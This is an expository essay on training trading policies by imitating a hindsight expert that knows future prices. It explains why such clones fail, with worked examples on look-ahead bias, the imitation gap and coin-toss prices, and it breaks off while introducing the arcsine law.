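# Imitating a trader with hindsight: why policies trained on actions chosen with future prices fail to transfer

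## Trading examples labelled with knowledge of the whole day

Hindsight imitation is a way of training automated traders. A programmer takes a record of past prices, computes the trades that would have earned the most, and trains a program to make those trades from the information a trader had at the time. This method needs no human demonstrations, and the computed trades involve no guesswork because all the prices are known. But those trades depend on later prices, which a program trading live doesn't have.

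*Adaptive Quantitative Trading* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a program trained to trade Chinese stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) minute by minute. Its target at each step comes from a "prophetic trading expert" that knows the whole day's prices. The expert goes long (buys now to sell later) at the day's lowest price and goes short (sells now to buy back later) at the day's highest. Because it can bet in either direction, it profits whichever extreme comes first.

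Their printed formula gives the expert's action at minute t as follows, with n the number of minutes in a trading day:

- long, if t is the minute with the lowest opening price in the window from t − n to t;
- short, if t is the minute with the highest opening price in that window.

Taken literally, the formula uses no future prices. The window ends at t, and any trader can check at that moment whether the current price is the lowest of the last n minutes. Suppose the prices of a very short day are 100, 102, 101 and 104. The literal rule goes short at 102, the highest price so far, and has lost 2 by the time the price reaches 104. With knowledge of the whole day, the expert goes long at 100 and short at 104. Liu and colleagues write that the expert acts in hindsight, and they describe the window as the prices "of the day", so the whole-day meaning is much more likely and the printed indices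 are probably a slip. The difference matters because anyone who rebuilt the method from the formula alone would get an expert that sells every new high and buys every new low.

### Policies, rewards and experts

A *policy* is a rule that maps what the decision-maker has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its *history* is everything it has observed by the time it must act. In the system of Liu and colleagues, the history contains past and current prices, technical indicators and account profits, and the program's own earlier actions. A policy is *non-anticipating* if its action depends only on its history. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) makes this the condition for a valid trading rule. Every policy that trades real money meets it, because future data is not available when the policy acts.

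The *reward* is the number that scores each step. About the simplest version in use comes from Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*:

reward = position × next return − fee × size of the change in position

If profit is measured in price changes instead of returns, a trader who starts with nothing, buys one unit just before the price rises by 2, and pays a fee of 0.25 earns 1.75 on that step. Liu and colleagues also subtract slippage, the gap between the quoted price and the price a trader gets, and they train on a risk-adjusted score instead of raw profit.

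*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy on rewards alone. The program tries actions, collects the rewards that follow, and shifts towards the actions that led to larger totals. It needs no expert, but it needs a lot of trial and error, and in a market with fees most random trading loses money. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for using demonstrations.

*Behavioural cloning* is supervised learning from recorded observations, each paired with the expert's action. The resulting policy is the *clone*. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) credits imitation learning to Pomerleau's 1988 work and gives a human driver as an example of the expert. A driver sees roughly the same road as a policy that receives camera images. A *hindsight expert*, by contrast, computes its actions from the complete price record, including prices after the moment of action.

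Those later prices are *privileged information*, which is available during training but not when the policy is deployed. Privileged information need not concern the future. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the reference trader tracks a hidden market trend using the full sequence of noisy signals, while the trained policies receive only the current signal. At the highest noise level, 49 of 50 policies were wrongly inactive when judged against that reference. The count fell to 38 when Zeng and colleagues averaged the reference's valuations over all the situations those policies could not tell apart. Some of the apparent errors therefore came from comparing the policies with a trader that had more information, and training the policies could not have removed those errors.

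### Why the labels cost almost nothing

If prices do not react to a trader's orders, a price record shows what would have happened had the trader acted differently. The market would have gone on to 101 and 104 whether or not anyone bought one unit at 100. The record can therefore be used to simulate any sequence of trades and calculate its score with simple arithmetic. A record of someone driving cannot be used this way, because it does not show what would have happened had the driver turned left.

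Boyarshinov and Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Efficient Computation of Optimal Trading Strategies*, state the assumption explicitly as "No Market Impact" and consider it mild in liquid markets such as foreign exchange. They also proposed learning to spot good opportunities by emulating the optimal strategy, as others later did. This involves computing the best trades on historical data and looking for indicators that accompany them. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where the program's actions change its account but not the market. Qin, Sun and colleagues (2023), who trade cryptocurrency second by second in *EarnHFT*, point out that this makes trading unusual among reinforcement learning problems. In most of them even expert demonstrations are hard to get, whereas here a programmer can compute the best action for any situation in the record.

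Replay has uses beyond demonstrations. In *AllocFlow* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the program proposes eight portfolios at a given hour and scores them all on the recorded prices for the next 24 hours. This comparison assumes that holding a different portfolio would not have changed the prices.

The assumption is weakest for large orders. *Universal Trading for Order Execution with Oracle Policy Distillation* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studies how to sell a fixed number of shares within a day without driving the price down. It applies a penalty proportional to the square of the fraction of the order sold at each step, and assumes that the market recovers by the next step. The program of Qin and colleagues models the effect of order size in more detail. It fills orders from the recorded order book (the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell), so a larger purchase uses up the cheapest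 offers and moves on to more expensive ones. A second later, however, the program returns to the recorded book, which doesn't reflect the purchase.

Both devices make a trade more expensive but leave later prices unchanged, as replay requires. A trader large enough to move prices for longer than one step would therefore be learning from a day that could not have occurred with its orders in the market. This problem seems especially serious for the prophetic expert, because the lowest price of a day may have been available for only a few contracts.

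### Computing the perfect trades

Finding the day's lowest and highest prices takes one pass through the record. The resulting labels are crude because they leave out fees and the smaller swings between the extremes.

Suppose that, with the earlier prices of 100, 102, 101 and 104, the trader can hold one unit or nothing and must finish with nothing. One round trip, from 100 to 104, takes two orders and gains 4 before fees. Two round trips, from 100 to 102 and from 101 to 104, take four orders and gain 5. At a fee of 0.25 per order, one round trip nets 3.5 and two net 4. At a fee of 1, one nets 2 and two net 1. The plans tie at a fee of 0.5, because the two extra orders then cost 1, the same amount the trader saves by avoiding the dip from 102 to 101.

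With four prices anyone can list the possibilities. With n prices and two possible positions there are on the order of 2ⁿ sequences, and listing them is hopeless. The standard way round this is dynamic programming, which solves the problem one time step at a time and stores the best result for each position the trader might be in. Qin and colleagues work backwards from the end of the record. For each time t, current position p and next position a, they fill in one entry of a table. With a flat fee in place of their order-book costs, the entry is:

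Q(t, p, a) = a × (price at t+1 − price at t) − fee × |a − p| + the largest Q(t+1, a, a′) over all a′

Each entry is the gain or loss over the next step, minus the cost of getting into position, plus the best total attainable after that. The expert's action at time t is the a with the largest entry. The table below lists the prices in the order the computation reaches them, with the best attainable total at each price and the action that attains it.

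| Price | Fee 0.25, holding nothing | Fee 0.25, holding one unit | Fee 1, holding nothing | Fee 1, holding one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 0 (stay out) | −0.25 (sell) | 0 (stay out) | −1 (sell) |
| 101 | 2.5 (buy) | 2.75 (hold) | 1 (buy) | 2 (hold) |
| 102 | 2.5 (stay out) | 2.25 (sell) | 1 (stay out) | 1 (hold) |
| 100 | 4 (buy) | – | 2 (buy) | – |

Reading upwards from the bottom row gives the expert's trades in chronological order. At a fee of 0.25, it buys at 100, sells at 102, buys at 101 and sells at 104. At a fee of 1, it buys at 100 and holds until it sells at 104.

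In the row for 102, a deployed policy holding a unit has received only the prices 100 and 102. Whether the correct label is "sell" or "hold" depends on the fee, which can be given to the policy, and on the next two prices, 101 and 104, which cannot. If the next price had been 103 instead of 101, "hold" would have been correct at either fee.

Qin and colleagues call the entries in their table optimal action values. This can be confusing, because *action value* usually means the expected total reward from taking an action now and then acting as well as possible without foresight. Each entry in this table is the total reward along one recorded path, with perfect foresight at every later step. The average of such totals over possible futures is a different quantity, called the *hindsight value*.

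Boyarshinov and Magdon-Ismail run the computation forwards, then trace the best path back, and prove that the time needed grows only in proportion to the length of the record. Records of the size that Qin and colleagues use, about four million seconds for each currency pair, are therefore no obstacle. They also prove that the hindsight trader never loses more over any stretch of trading than the cost of one exit and one re-entry, because it would exit to avoid a larger loss. A policy that learns only from its demonstrations therefore never sees an expert with a larger loss. In the example, the expert sits through the fall from 102 to 101 when the fee is 1, because avoiding it would cost 2, but exits before the fall when the fee is 0.25.

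An unconstrained hindsight trader tends to trade very often because any swing larger than the fees is profitable. Boyarshinov and Magdon-Ismail therefore give a version limited to K round trips, which adds a count of trades to the table and takes K times as long. *ArchetypeTrader* (Zong, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cuts cryptocurrency records into twelve-hour windows of 72 ten-minute bars and allows the planner only one change of position in each. On the four example prices, this planner would buy at 100 and hold to the end at either fee.

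They argue that labelling every profitable fluctuation gives the learner too much noise, and that allowing one trade per window keeps only the main movement. This seems reasonable, but each remaining trade still relies on just as much foresight, because picking the single best entry in a twelve-hour window requires knowing the prices for all twelve hours.

Some decisions by nature involve only one trade. In *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios*, Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) consider a trader who has sold a pair of options on the S&P 500 index, a bet that the index will stay near its current level. Every half hour the trader must either hold the position or close it. For each past position, a program uses the actual index and option prices and the costs of trading to find the most profitable moment to close. It labels every earlier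 moment "hold", and that moment and all later ones "exit". The sales study mentioned above labels finished conversations in the same way, with "wait" at each point before the best time to give up on a customer and "quit" at that time.

Fang and colleagues considered a direct search for the best sequence of sales too slow, so they used reinforcement learning to train a *teacher*, a model that supplies training targets, with future prices among its inputs. A *student* then receives only past market data and learns partly from its own rewards and partly by matching the teacher's actions, a technique called *distillation*. Unlike the table of Qin and colleagues, this teacher can make mistakes. However, their approach carries over more easily to problems where nobody knows how to compute the best actions, which is one of the reasons Fang and colleagues give for choosing it.

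### Future prices as inputs and future prices behind the labels

All of these methods deliberately use future prices to label training examples. This doesn't conflict with the practice of professional testers of trading systems, who spend much of their effort keeping future prices out of the policy's inputs.

A *backtest* is a simulation of a trading policy on past prices. Its results are meaningful only if each simulated decision uses what was known at that moment. Using later data is called *look-ahead bias*, and Fonseca (2026) writes in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* that the backtest then measures "foresight the live system could never have had". Many cases come from mundane choices, such as rescaling the data with an average over the whole sample, reading company accounts in their corrected form instead of as first published, or testing only on firms that survived.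 Fonseca makes the requirement precise by stating that if two price records agree up to time t and differ afterwards, the decision at t must be the same in both.

A violation can inflate a backtest enormously or not at all, depending on the leak. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from clean backtests on large American and Chinese companies and broke one rule at a time. They scored each run by its Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by the variability of returns. A simple linear regression on American shares with a five-day horizon had a clean Sharpe ratio of 0.68. Letting the model use a day's high, low, closing price and volume for simulated trades at that morning's opening price raised the ratio by 21.65. Replacing trailing averages with averages centred on the current day, which include prices from some days ahead, raised the clean ratio by 19.43.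 Rescaling the data with statistics from the full sample changed it by 0.00. Nobody could earn the inflated figures in real trading, and Zhang and colleagues built the impossible protocols to measure the inflation.

With language models, the leak can come from the training text. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* warns that if this text runs past the dates of the backtest, the model may reproduce what happened from memory. Fonseca adds that inspecting the code will not reveal this, since the explicit inputs may all be free of future information.

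Training targets, unlike inputs, can use future prices. In the clean reference runs of Zhang and colleagues, the inputs stop at today's close, and the labels are the returns over the following five or twenty days, which the model is trained to forecast. Fang and colleagues argue that their reward can likewise use prices from later in the day without leaking them to the student, because the reward never enters the student's inputs.

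Hindsight actions pass this test too, but they differ from ordinary forecasting labels. The return over the next five days describes what the market did, while "sell at 102" is a decision that was right only for someone who already knew that 101 and 104 were coming. A policy can learn from past data without such labels. In *AllocFlow*, Wang and colleagues use a teacher that builds each demonstration portfolio from information available at the time, and they use future prices only to score the results. Their program lost money when it trained on rewards without demonstrations, and they point out that the leading reinforcement-learning systems for cryptocurrency also guide their agents, using a hindsight-optimal oracle.

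The option traders' policy is trained on hindsight labels but uses no future data when it trades. It receives 17 input variables, including the time left to expiry, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the profit so far, all of which are known when it must decide. The labels come from 2016 to 2023, and the test runs from 2024 to 2026. Zong and colleagues likewise switch their planner off once training ends. Changing every price after a given moment would not change either policy's action at that moment, as Fonseca's condition requires. The same change to a training record could turn a label from "hold" to "exit", even though the policy's inputs at that moment stayed the same.

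## What a policy learns when it copies actions chosen with hindsight

The expert's label after the prices 100 and 102 could be "sell" or "hold", depending on what came next. A long price record will contain examples of both. The clone has to give the same answer each time it receives this history, so it cannot match the expert in both cases. Its answer depends on the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimizes.

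### What the clone converges to

Suppose that a history h occurs many times in the training record, and that the expert goes long in 90% of the cases and short in the other 10%. The clone outputs a probability p of going long. For choices between separate actions the usual measure is the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the clone gave to the expert's actual choice. Its average over the cases with this history is:

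−0.9 × ln p − 0.1 × ln(1 − p)

A clone with p = 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. At p = 0.99 the average is 0.47, because in one case out of ten the clone gave the expert's choice a probability of only 0.01. The minimum average loss is 0.33, at p = 0.9, where the clone's probability equals the expert's frequency.

The same holds for any number of actions. Let q(a) be the share of cases with history h in which the expert chose action a, and let π(a) be the clone's probability for a. The clone's average loss exceeds the loss of a clone that outputs q itself by:

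Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) / π(a))

This excess is never negative. The proof needs only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality at x = 1 alone. Put x = π(a)/q(a), multiply by q(a), and add up over the actions that the expert sometimes takes:

Σ q(a) × ln(π(a) / q(a)) ≤ Σ π(a) − Σ q(a) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the expert's shares sum to 1 and the clone's probabilities for those actions sum to at most 1. Reversing the sign proves the claim, and the excess is zero only if π = q. So a clone that can set its probabilities separately for each history does best by matching the expert's frequencies at every history.

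Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this for any teacher with private information and call it "policy averaging". They assume a finite number of situations and actions, training situations drawn from a fixed distribution, a learner that can represent every policy that depends only on its own observations, and training that finds the exact minimum. Real networks meet the last two conditions only approximately. The private information can be about anything, including future prices. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, derive the same target for a learner that copies an expert with a complete view of its surroundings.

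If the clone outputs a position size instead of probabilities, it is usually trained with squared loss. With "long one unit" coded as +1 and "short one unit" as −1, the average squared error of any output g is the variance of the labels plus (g − average label)², so the best output is the average label. In the example this is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the clone holds 0.8 units long, a position the expert never took. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that absolute loss gives the median of the training samples instead of the mean. The median label here is +1, so the clone would hold a full unit long.

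The programmer must also decide how a log-loss clone turns its learned probabilities into actions. The *sampling clone* draws each action at random with those probabilities, while the *most-common-label clone* always takes the most probable action.

More data does not change the action frequencies that the clone learns to match. If the expert goes long in 90% of cases with the same history, the standard error of the estimated frequency is 3 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.3 with 10,000. The extra cases bring the clone closer to going long 90% of the time, but they don't help it identify the other 10% of cases. A larger network can fit the frequencies of more histories at once, but it has the same inputs. New inputs help only if they add information about the expert's choice.

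Theoretical guarantees for imitation don't remove the obstacle either. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) cites a result that, in the worst case, imitation amounts to learning the expert's distribution over whole sequences of situations and actions. The closer the learner gets to that distribution, the less reward it loses. In the example, the expert's sequences always pair "long" with a rise and "short" with a fall. A policy that can't see future prices can't produce those pairings consistently, so its distance from the expert can't be reduced to zero or arbitrarily close to it.

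A large network can appear to fall below this floor on its training data. Real price histories hardly ever repeat exactly, so the network may memorise a separate label for each one and reproduce the expert's trades almost perfectly. The proof still holds because it concerns the average over every future that could follow a history, while a memorised label reflects only the one that occurred. The network's apparent foresight disappears on new prices.

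### A profitable expert and a losing clone

Suppose the price rises by 1 with probability 0.9 and falls by 20 with probability 0.1, and nothing in the history indicates which will happen. The trader must go long or short by one unit and pays no fees. The average price change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

| Policy | Position | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight expert | long before a rise, short before a fall | 2.9 |
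| Best policy without foresight | always short | 1.1 |
| Sampling clone | long with probability 0.9 | −0.88 |
| Squared-loss clone | always 0.8 units long | −0.88 |
| Commonest-label clone | always long | −1.1 |

The sampling clone goes long exactly as often as the expert does, but not always at the right times. It is long during a rise in 81% of cases and short during a fall in 1%, which adds 0.81 + 0.20 to its average profit. It is short during a rise in 9% of cases, which costs 0.09, and long during a fall in another 9%, which costs 1.80. Its average profit is therefore −0.88. The squared-loss clone has the same average profit because profit is proportional to position size, but its results vary less from case to case.

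The sampling clone's imitation gap is 2.9 − (−0.88) = 3.78. Of this, 1.8 is the expert's advantage over the best policy without foresight, and no training method can recover it. *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls such experts "Impossibly Good" and treats the best policy available on the learner's own information as the sensible goal. The remaining 1.98 is how far the clone falls below that goal. A policy with the same inputs could avoid this loss by staying short.

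The avoidable part arises because a label records which action was best but not by how much. Suppose the rare fall were 5 instead of 20. The expert would still go long before every rise and short before every fall, so the labels, and the clones trained on them, would be the same. But the average price change would now be +0.4, and the clone that always picks the most common label would earn 0.4 instead of losing 1.1. That clone breaks even when the fall is 9. The labels are the same whether the fall is larger or smaller than that, so no method that learns from them alone can determine whether its clone will make or lose money.

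Label accuracy, the share of the expert's actions that a policy matches, can even rank policies in the wrong order. The always-long policy agrees with the expert 90% of the time and the always-short policy 10% of the time. Selecting models by label accuracy would therefore discard the always-short policy, which is the only profitable policy in the table that can run without foresight.

If rises and falls were always the same size, the more common label would also mark the better position, and a clone that picks the most common label would be right. It can be wrong when the rarer outcome brings a much larger gain or loss. This is roughly the situation of the option sellers described earlier, who collect modest gains while the index is quiet and can lose many times as much in a sudden move. Their "hold" and "exit" labels don't record the size of those gains and losses.

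Some actions never appear among the labels. Suppose the price rises or falls by 1 with equal probability, opening a position costs 0.25, and the trader may also stay out. The hindsight expert always trades and earns 0.75, while the sampling clone buys or shorts at random and loses 0.25 on average. Staying out is the best policy without foresight but never the best action in hindsight, so the clone gives it a probability of zero.

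Weihs and colleagues give a more elaborate version with N doors. The first door opens with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. One of the others, picked at random each time, gives 2, and the rest give −2. An expert that is told which door gives 2 always opens it. The clone never enters the code and picks among the other doors at random, for an average reward of −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), or about −0.67 with four doors. Training the clone further on rewards may not help, because it first has to unlearn its habit of guessing and then find the code, which may be long, by trial and error.

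Experts with private information also have no reason to show how to get it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one of two doors hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. An agent can pay 1 to listen for the tiger first. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens, so a policy that copies it opens a door at random and gets −45 on average. Listening first gives 9 if hearing is perfect and there is no discount for delay. This failure matters less when a program trains on replayed prices, because the prices arrive whatever the program does. The nearest equivalent to listening is staying out of the market until more prices have arrived.

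### When foresight is worth little and copying it costs a lot

Copying an expert with foresight can do significant harm even if the expert does hardly better than the best policy without foresight. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A sailor who wants the shortest trip must choose between two routes before knowing the wind.

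| Wind | Probability | Time on route 1 | Time on route 2 | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 | route 2 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 | route 1 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 | |

Without foresight, the sailor should always take route 2, which has an average time of 26.5. An expert that knows the wind has a travel time of 1 in an east wind and 50 in a west wind, for an average of 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 50 = 25.99. Knowing the wind perfectly shortens the average trip by only 0.51, or about 2%.

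Sinclair and colleagues' table lets us work out what a clone would do, though they do not do so themselves. The expert chooses route 1 in 51% of cases. A clone that copies the most common label always takes route 1 and needs 74.5 on average. The sampling clone takes it 51% of the time and needs 0.51 × 74.5 + 0.49 × 26.5 = 50.98, nearly twice as long as a sailor who always takes route 2. The "route 1" labels come from west winds, when route 1 is faster than route 2 by 1, but in an east wind it is slower by 99. Training gives each label the same weight, however much time the expert saved by its choice.

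The expert's advantage can also be large when the clone loses nothing that it could have earned. If the price rises or falls by 10 with equal probability and trading is free, an expert with perfect foresight earns 10 per step, while every policy without foresight, including the clone, earns 0 on average. An estimate of what foresight would be worth is therefore a poor guide to how much a clone would lose, because that loss depends on how the amounts at stake relate to the actions the expert chose.

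Sinclair and colleagues use the hindsight results to score every action by its average return, "instead of mimicking the hindsight-optimal actions directly". In this example, the scores are the two averages in the last row, and route 2 has the better one.

### Why a forecast target does not cause the same failure

Models that forecast the next price change also train on information from the future, but this alone does not make trading on their forecasts unprofitable. With squared loss, the forecast converges to the average price change given the history, by the same argument that gave the average label. In the trading example, that average is −1.1. A trader who goes short whenever the forecast is negative therefore earns 1.1 on average, the most that any policy without foresight can earn.

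The difference lies in the order of two operations. Write r for the coming price change and sign(r) for the expert's action, which is +1 before a rise and −1 before a fall:

- A forecaster averages first and then chooses: sign(average of r) = sign(−1.1) = −1.
- A clone learns from choices that the expert has already made, and averages those: average of sign(r) = 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8.

Averaging first is safe here because profit is position times price change, so the average change determines the average profit of every position. The average includes the full size of the rare fall, which is lost in the choice between +1 and −1.

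A forecasting model can fail in the same way if its target or loss discards the size of the price changes. A model trained with absolute loss predicts the median price change, which is +1, so the trader goes long and loses 1.1 on average. A model that predicts only "up" or "down" gives the same 90% as the clone, because the two sets of labels are identical in this example. Forecasting the most likely future and planning for it has the same weakness. In the sailing example, the more likely wind is west, and the best route in a west wind is route 1, which takes 74.5 on average. Forecasts of the average time on each route would give 74.5 and 26.5, and the sailor would choose correctly.

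An average price change is also not enough for some trades. The option seller profits in a quiet market and loses money in one that is about to jump up or down by 10% with equal probability, but the average change is zero in both. This trader would need a forecast of the position's profit or of the whole range of possible index moves. Forecasting can also be difficult in practice. Sinclair and colleagues, who study the allocation of computing jobs to servers, report that requests follow daily and weekly patterns but fluctuate so strongly in the short term that detailed forecasts are hard to make. This leads to larger forecast errors, which are a separate problem from choosing the wrong target.

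### When copying the expert loses nothing

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state that the imitation gap is zero if, given the student's observation, the teacher's action is independent of everything else the teacher observes. A hindsight expert meets this condition if future prices don't help predict its action once the history is known. A deterministic expert meets it only if each history has a single label.

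Even when the future is uncertain, a clone can copy the expert perfectly if the expert would take the same action in every possible future. If the price is going to rise by either 1 or 20, the expert goes long in both cases. If the fee is larger than any possible gain, the expert always stays out. A trader who must end the day with no holdings has to sell at the last price, whatever happens overnight. Such cases exist in trading, but there is little reason to use a hindsight expert for them.

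Where the condition fails, no learner can reduce the log loss to zero. Mammadov and colleagues show that the minimum loss, called the *irreducible imitation loss*, is strictly positive whenever two situations that look the same to the learner occur with nonzero probability and lead the expert to act differently. For log loss and a deterministic expert, this minimum equals the entropy of the expert's action given the history, which measures how unpredictable the action is. It is 0.33 in the trading example and 0.69 in the sailing example, where the expert's action is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. When a training curve levels off at 0.33, the curve alone doesn't show whether the loss has reached its minimum or a better network could lower it.

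The irreducible log loss measures disagreement with the expert, which is a poor guide to how much the clone earns. Mismatched labels are harmless if the competing actions earn the same, as in the market that moves by 10 either way. Warrington and colleagues warn that even a small remaining divergence can come with arbitrarily low reward. If the price in the trading example instead rises by 1 with probability 0.999 and falls by 2,000 with probability 0.001, the irreducible log loss drops from 0.33 to 0.008, and the clone matches the expert almost all the time. But the expert earns about 3 on average and the sampling clone loses about 1, so the imitation gap is 4.0, slightly more than before.

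*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that explains why near-certainty about the next price move is not enough. The paper studies robots whose teachers observe a hidden state. It defines the *decodability error* as 1 minus the probability of the likeliest hidden state given the history, averaged over histories. With total reward scaled to run from 0 to 1, a student that samples from its teacher's possible actions loses at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. If we treat the coming price move as the hidden state, the original example has an error of 0.1 and profits from −20 to 20, a range of 40, so the bound is 2 × 0.1 × 40 = 8. In the version with the rare crash, the error is a hundred times smaller, at 0.001, but the range is a hundred times larger, at 4,000, so the bound is still 8.

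In other fields, the learner can often infer the teacher's private information from past observations. A single camera image doesn't show how fast a robot is moving, but a few successive images nearly do. In a theoretical analysis, Song and colleagues find that copying a privileged teacher can compete with reinforcement learning when the hidden state evolves without randomness, but that random changes can cause an error that copying cannot remove. In their simulated walking and running tasks, copying became less competitive as they added noise to the motors. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) examines hidden facts that stay fixed for a whole episode and that a learner can gradually identify. If the learner can also recover from its early mistakes, suitable training lets it match the expert's average reward over time.

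A stable feature of a market, such as how quickly its prices return to normal after a jump, could be a hidden fact of this kind. The next unexpected price move is different because the history reveals it only after the trader has had to act, and by then the trader faces another unexpected move. This makes hindsight experts particularly hard to copy.

### Errors that grow as the clone drifts

Behavioural cloning has an older and better-known weakness, which occurs even when the expert has no extra information. A small mistake can put the clone in a position that the expert never took. The training record has no examples for that position, so the clone is more likely to make further mistakes, which take it further from what the expert did. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the classic bound on the resulting loss as T²ε, for T decisions and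 a training error of ε. T is squared because a first mistake can happen at any step and its effects can last for the rest of the episode. With 240 decisions and an error of 0.001, the bound is 57.6 steps' worth of reward. If each mistake affected only its own step, the bound would be 0.24.

Drift does not cause the losses in the trading and sailing examples. Each example has a single decision, so the clone has no time to drift, and the figures assume perfect training (ε = 0). Better training shrinks the T²ε term towards zero but does not change the −0.88.

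The usual fix for drift is on-policy training, in which the learner acts and the expert labels each situation it reaches. Warrington and colleagues tested this with an expert that had private information. Their agent has to cross a frozen lake. Each move gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives 20, and stepping on weak ice gives −100. The expert knows where the weak ice is, so it walks straight across, avoiding it, and averages 10.66. The learner cannot tell where the ice is weak, so it should walk round the lake, for a reward of 4. Even with on-policy training, it learned to walk straight across and averaged −26.6.

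Replayed prices make drift unusually easy to correct. The tables of Qin and colleagues already contain a label for any position the clone reaches, including losing positions the expert would never hold. But each label still depends on later prices, so the clone converges to another average over possible futures.

The two problems can also combine, because a record of the expert's trading contains clues about the future. Suppose the price is 100 for two minutes and then moves to 101 or 99 with equal probability. The expert takes the right position in the first minute and keeps it in the second. If the clone's history includes its current position, as it does in the system of Liu and colleagues, then in the training data a long position in the second minute is always followed by a rise. The clone learns to keep its position with complete certainty, and its log loss for that minute is zero.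 In live trading, the clone picks its first position at random, so the position doesn't predict the next price, but the clone keeps it with the same certainty.

The fixed distribution in Weihs and colleagues' proposition matters here because the clone matches the expert's frequencies in the situations in the training record, which include the expert's own trades. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* likewise finds that on-policy learners can approach the expert's average reward, while learners trained only on the expert's records do poorly.

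On-policy labels remove the false certainty from the example. When the clone is long in the second minute, "stay long" and "switch to short" are now equally common labels, so it gives each a probability of one half. These probabilities are correct for live trading, but the clone's profit before fees is still zero. With a fee of 0.25 per unit, ignoring the cost of closing the position, it is worse off than the first clone. Both pay 0.25 to open a position, but the corrected clone also switches sides half the time at 0.5 per switch, so it pays 0.5 on average.

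## Trying to buy at the day's low before the low is known

A price that moves like a fair coin toss shows most clearly what a clone can learn from the prophetic expert of Liu and colleagues. Nobody can predict the direction of such a price, so no pattern the clone finds in the labels can help it make money.

Suppose the price starts at 100 and then moves three times, up or down by 1 with equal probability, giving eight equally likely paths. If the price reaches its low or high more than once, the first time counts. The expert opens a position at whichever extreme comes first and closes it at the other, so before fees it earns the *range*, the difference between the high and the low.

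| Prices at times 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Time of the low | Expert's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 102, 103 | 0 | 3 |
| 100, 101, 102, 101 | 0 | 2 |
| 100, 101, 100, 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 100, 101, 100, 99 | 3 | 2 |
| 100, 99, 100, 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 100, 99, 100, 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 100, 99, 98, 99 | 2 | 2 |
| 100, 99, 98, 97 | 3 | 3 |

The low comes at time 0 in three paths, at time 1 in two, at time 2 in one and at time 3 in two. The expert earns 16 over the eight paths, an average of 2, and never less than 1.

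Every non-anticipating policy has an average profit of 0 before fees. It must choose its position before the coin lands, and the next move averages zero after any history, so each step adds nothing to the average profit. In *Trading Prophets*, Correa, Cristi and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion from the optional stopping theorem, a general result about fair games.

For example, suppose a policy buys if the first move is a fall, then holds to the end. On the four paths that begin with a fall, it earns 2, 0, 0 and −2 before fees, which averages to zero. It trades on half of all days and pays 0.5 each time for two orders at 0.25, so it loses 0.25 a day on average. The expert pays 0.5 in fees every day and still nets 1.5.

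### What the clone learns from the labels

A clone trained to buy at the day's low must decide at each time whether the current price is that low. The label is "buy" if it is and "wait" otherwise. A price can be labeled "buy" only if it is below all earlier prices that day, and the opening price always meets this condition because no price comes before it.

| Time | Paths at a new low | Paths where this is also the day's low | Share labelled "buy" |
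|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The labels therefore contain patterns a clone can learn. The time of day and the distance from the running low (the lowest price so far) both help predict the label, and would do so equally well on new coin-toss prices. At time 3 the clone can identify the low with certainty, but the day is over, so a position opened then earns nothing.

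The eight paths have 32 labels. A policy that always waits matches 24 of them, or 75%. The most-common-label clone matches 26, or 81%, the most any policy without foresight can achieve. If the clone waits whenever the two labels are equally common, it buys only at the close and earns zero. Over a longer day with 240 one-minute prices, the policy that always waits matches 239 of 240 labels, or 99.6%.

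Being right about the low half the time doesn't help either. After a first fall to 99, "buy" is correct on two of the four possible paths. Holding to the close then earns 1 on average on those two paths and loses 1 on average on the other two, so the gains and losses cancel. They also cancel at the opening price, where "buy" is correct on three of the eight paths, with an average gain of 5/3, and wrong on five, with an average loss of 1.

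### When the extremes come and how far apart they are

As the moves become smaller and more frequent, the coin-toss walk approaches *Brownian motion*, the standard model of a price that moves continuously and at random. For a day of length T, Mori, Majumdar and Schehr (2019), in *Time between the maximum and the minimum of a stochastic process*, give the *arcsine law* for the time of the low:

probability that the low comes before time t = (2/π) × arcsin √(t/T)

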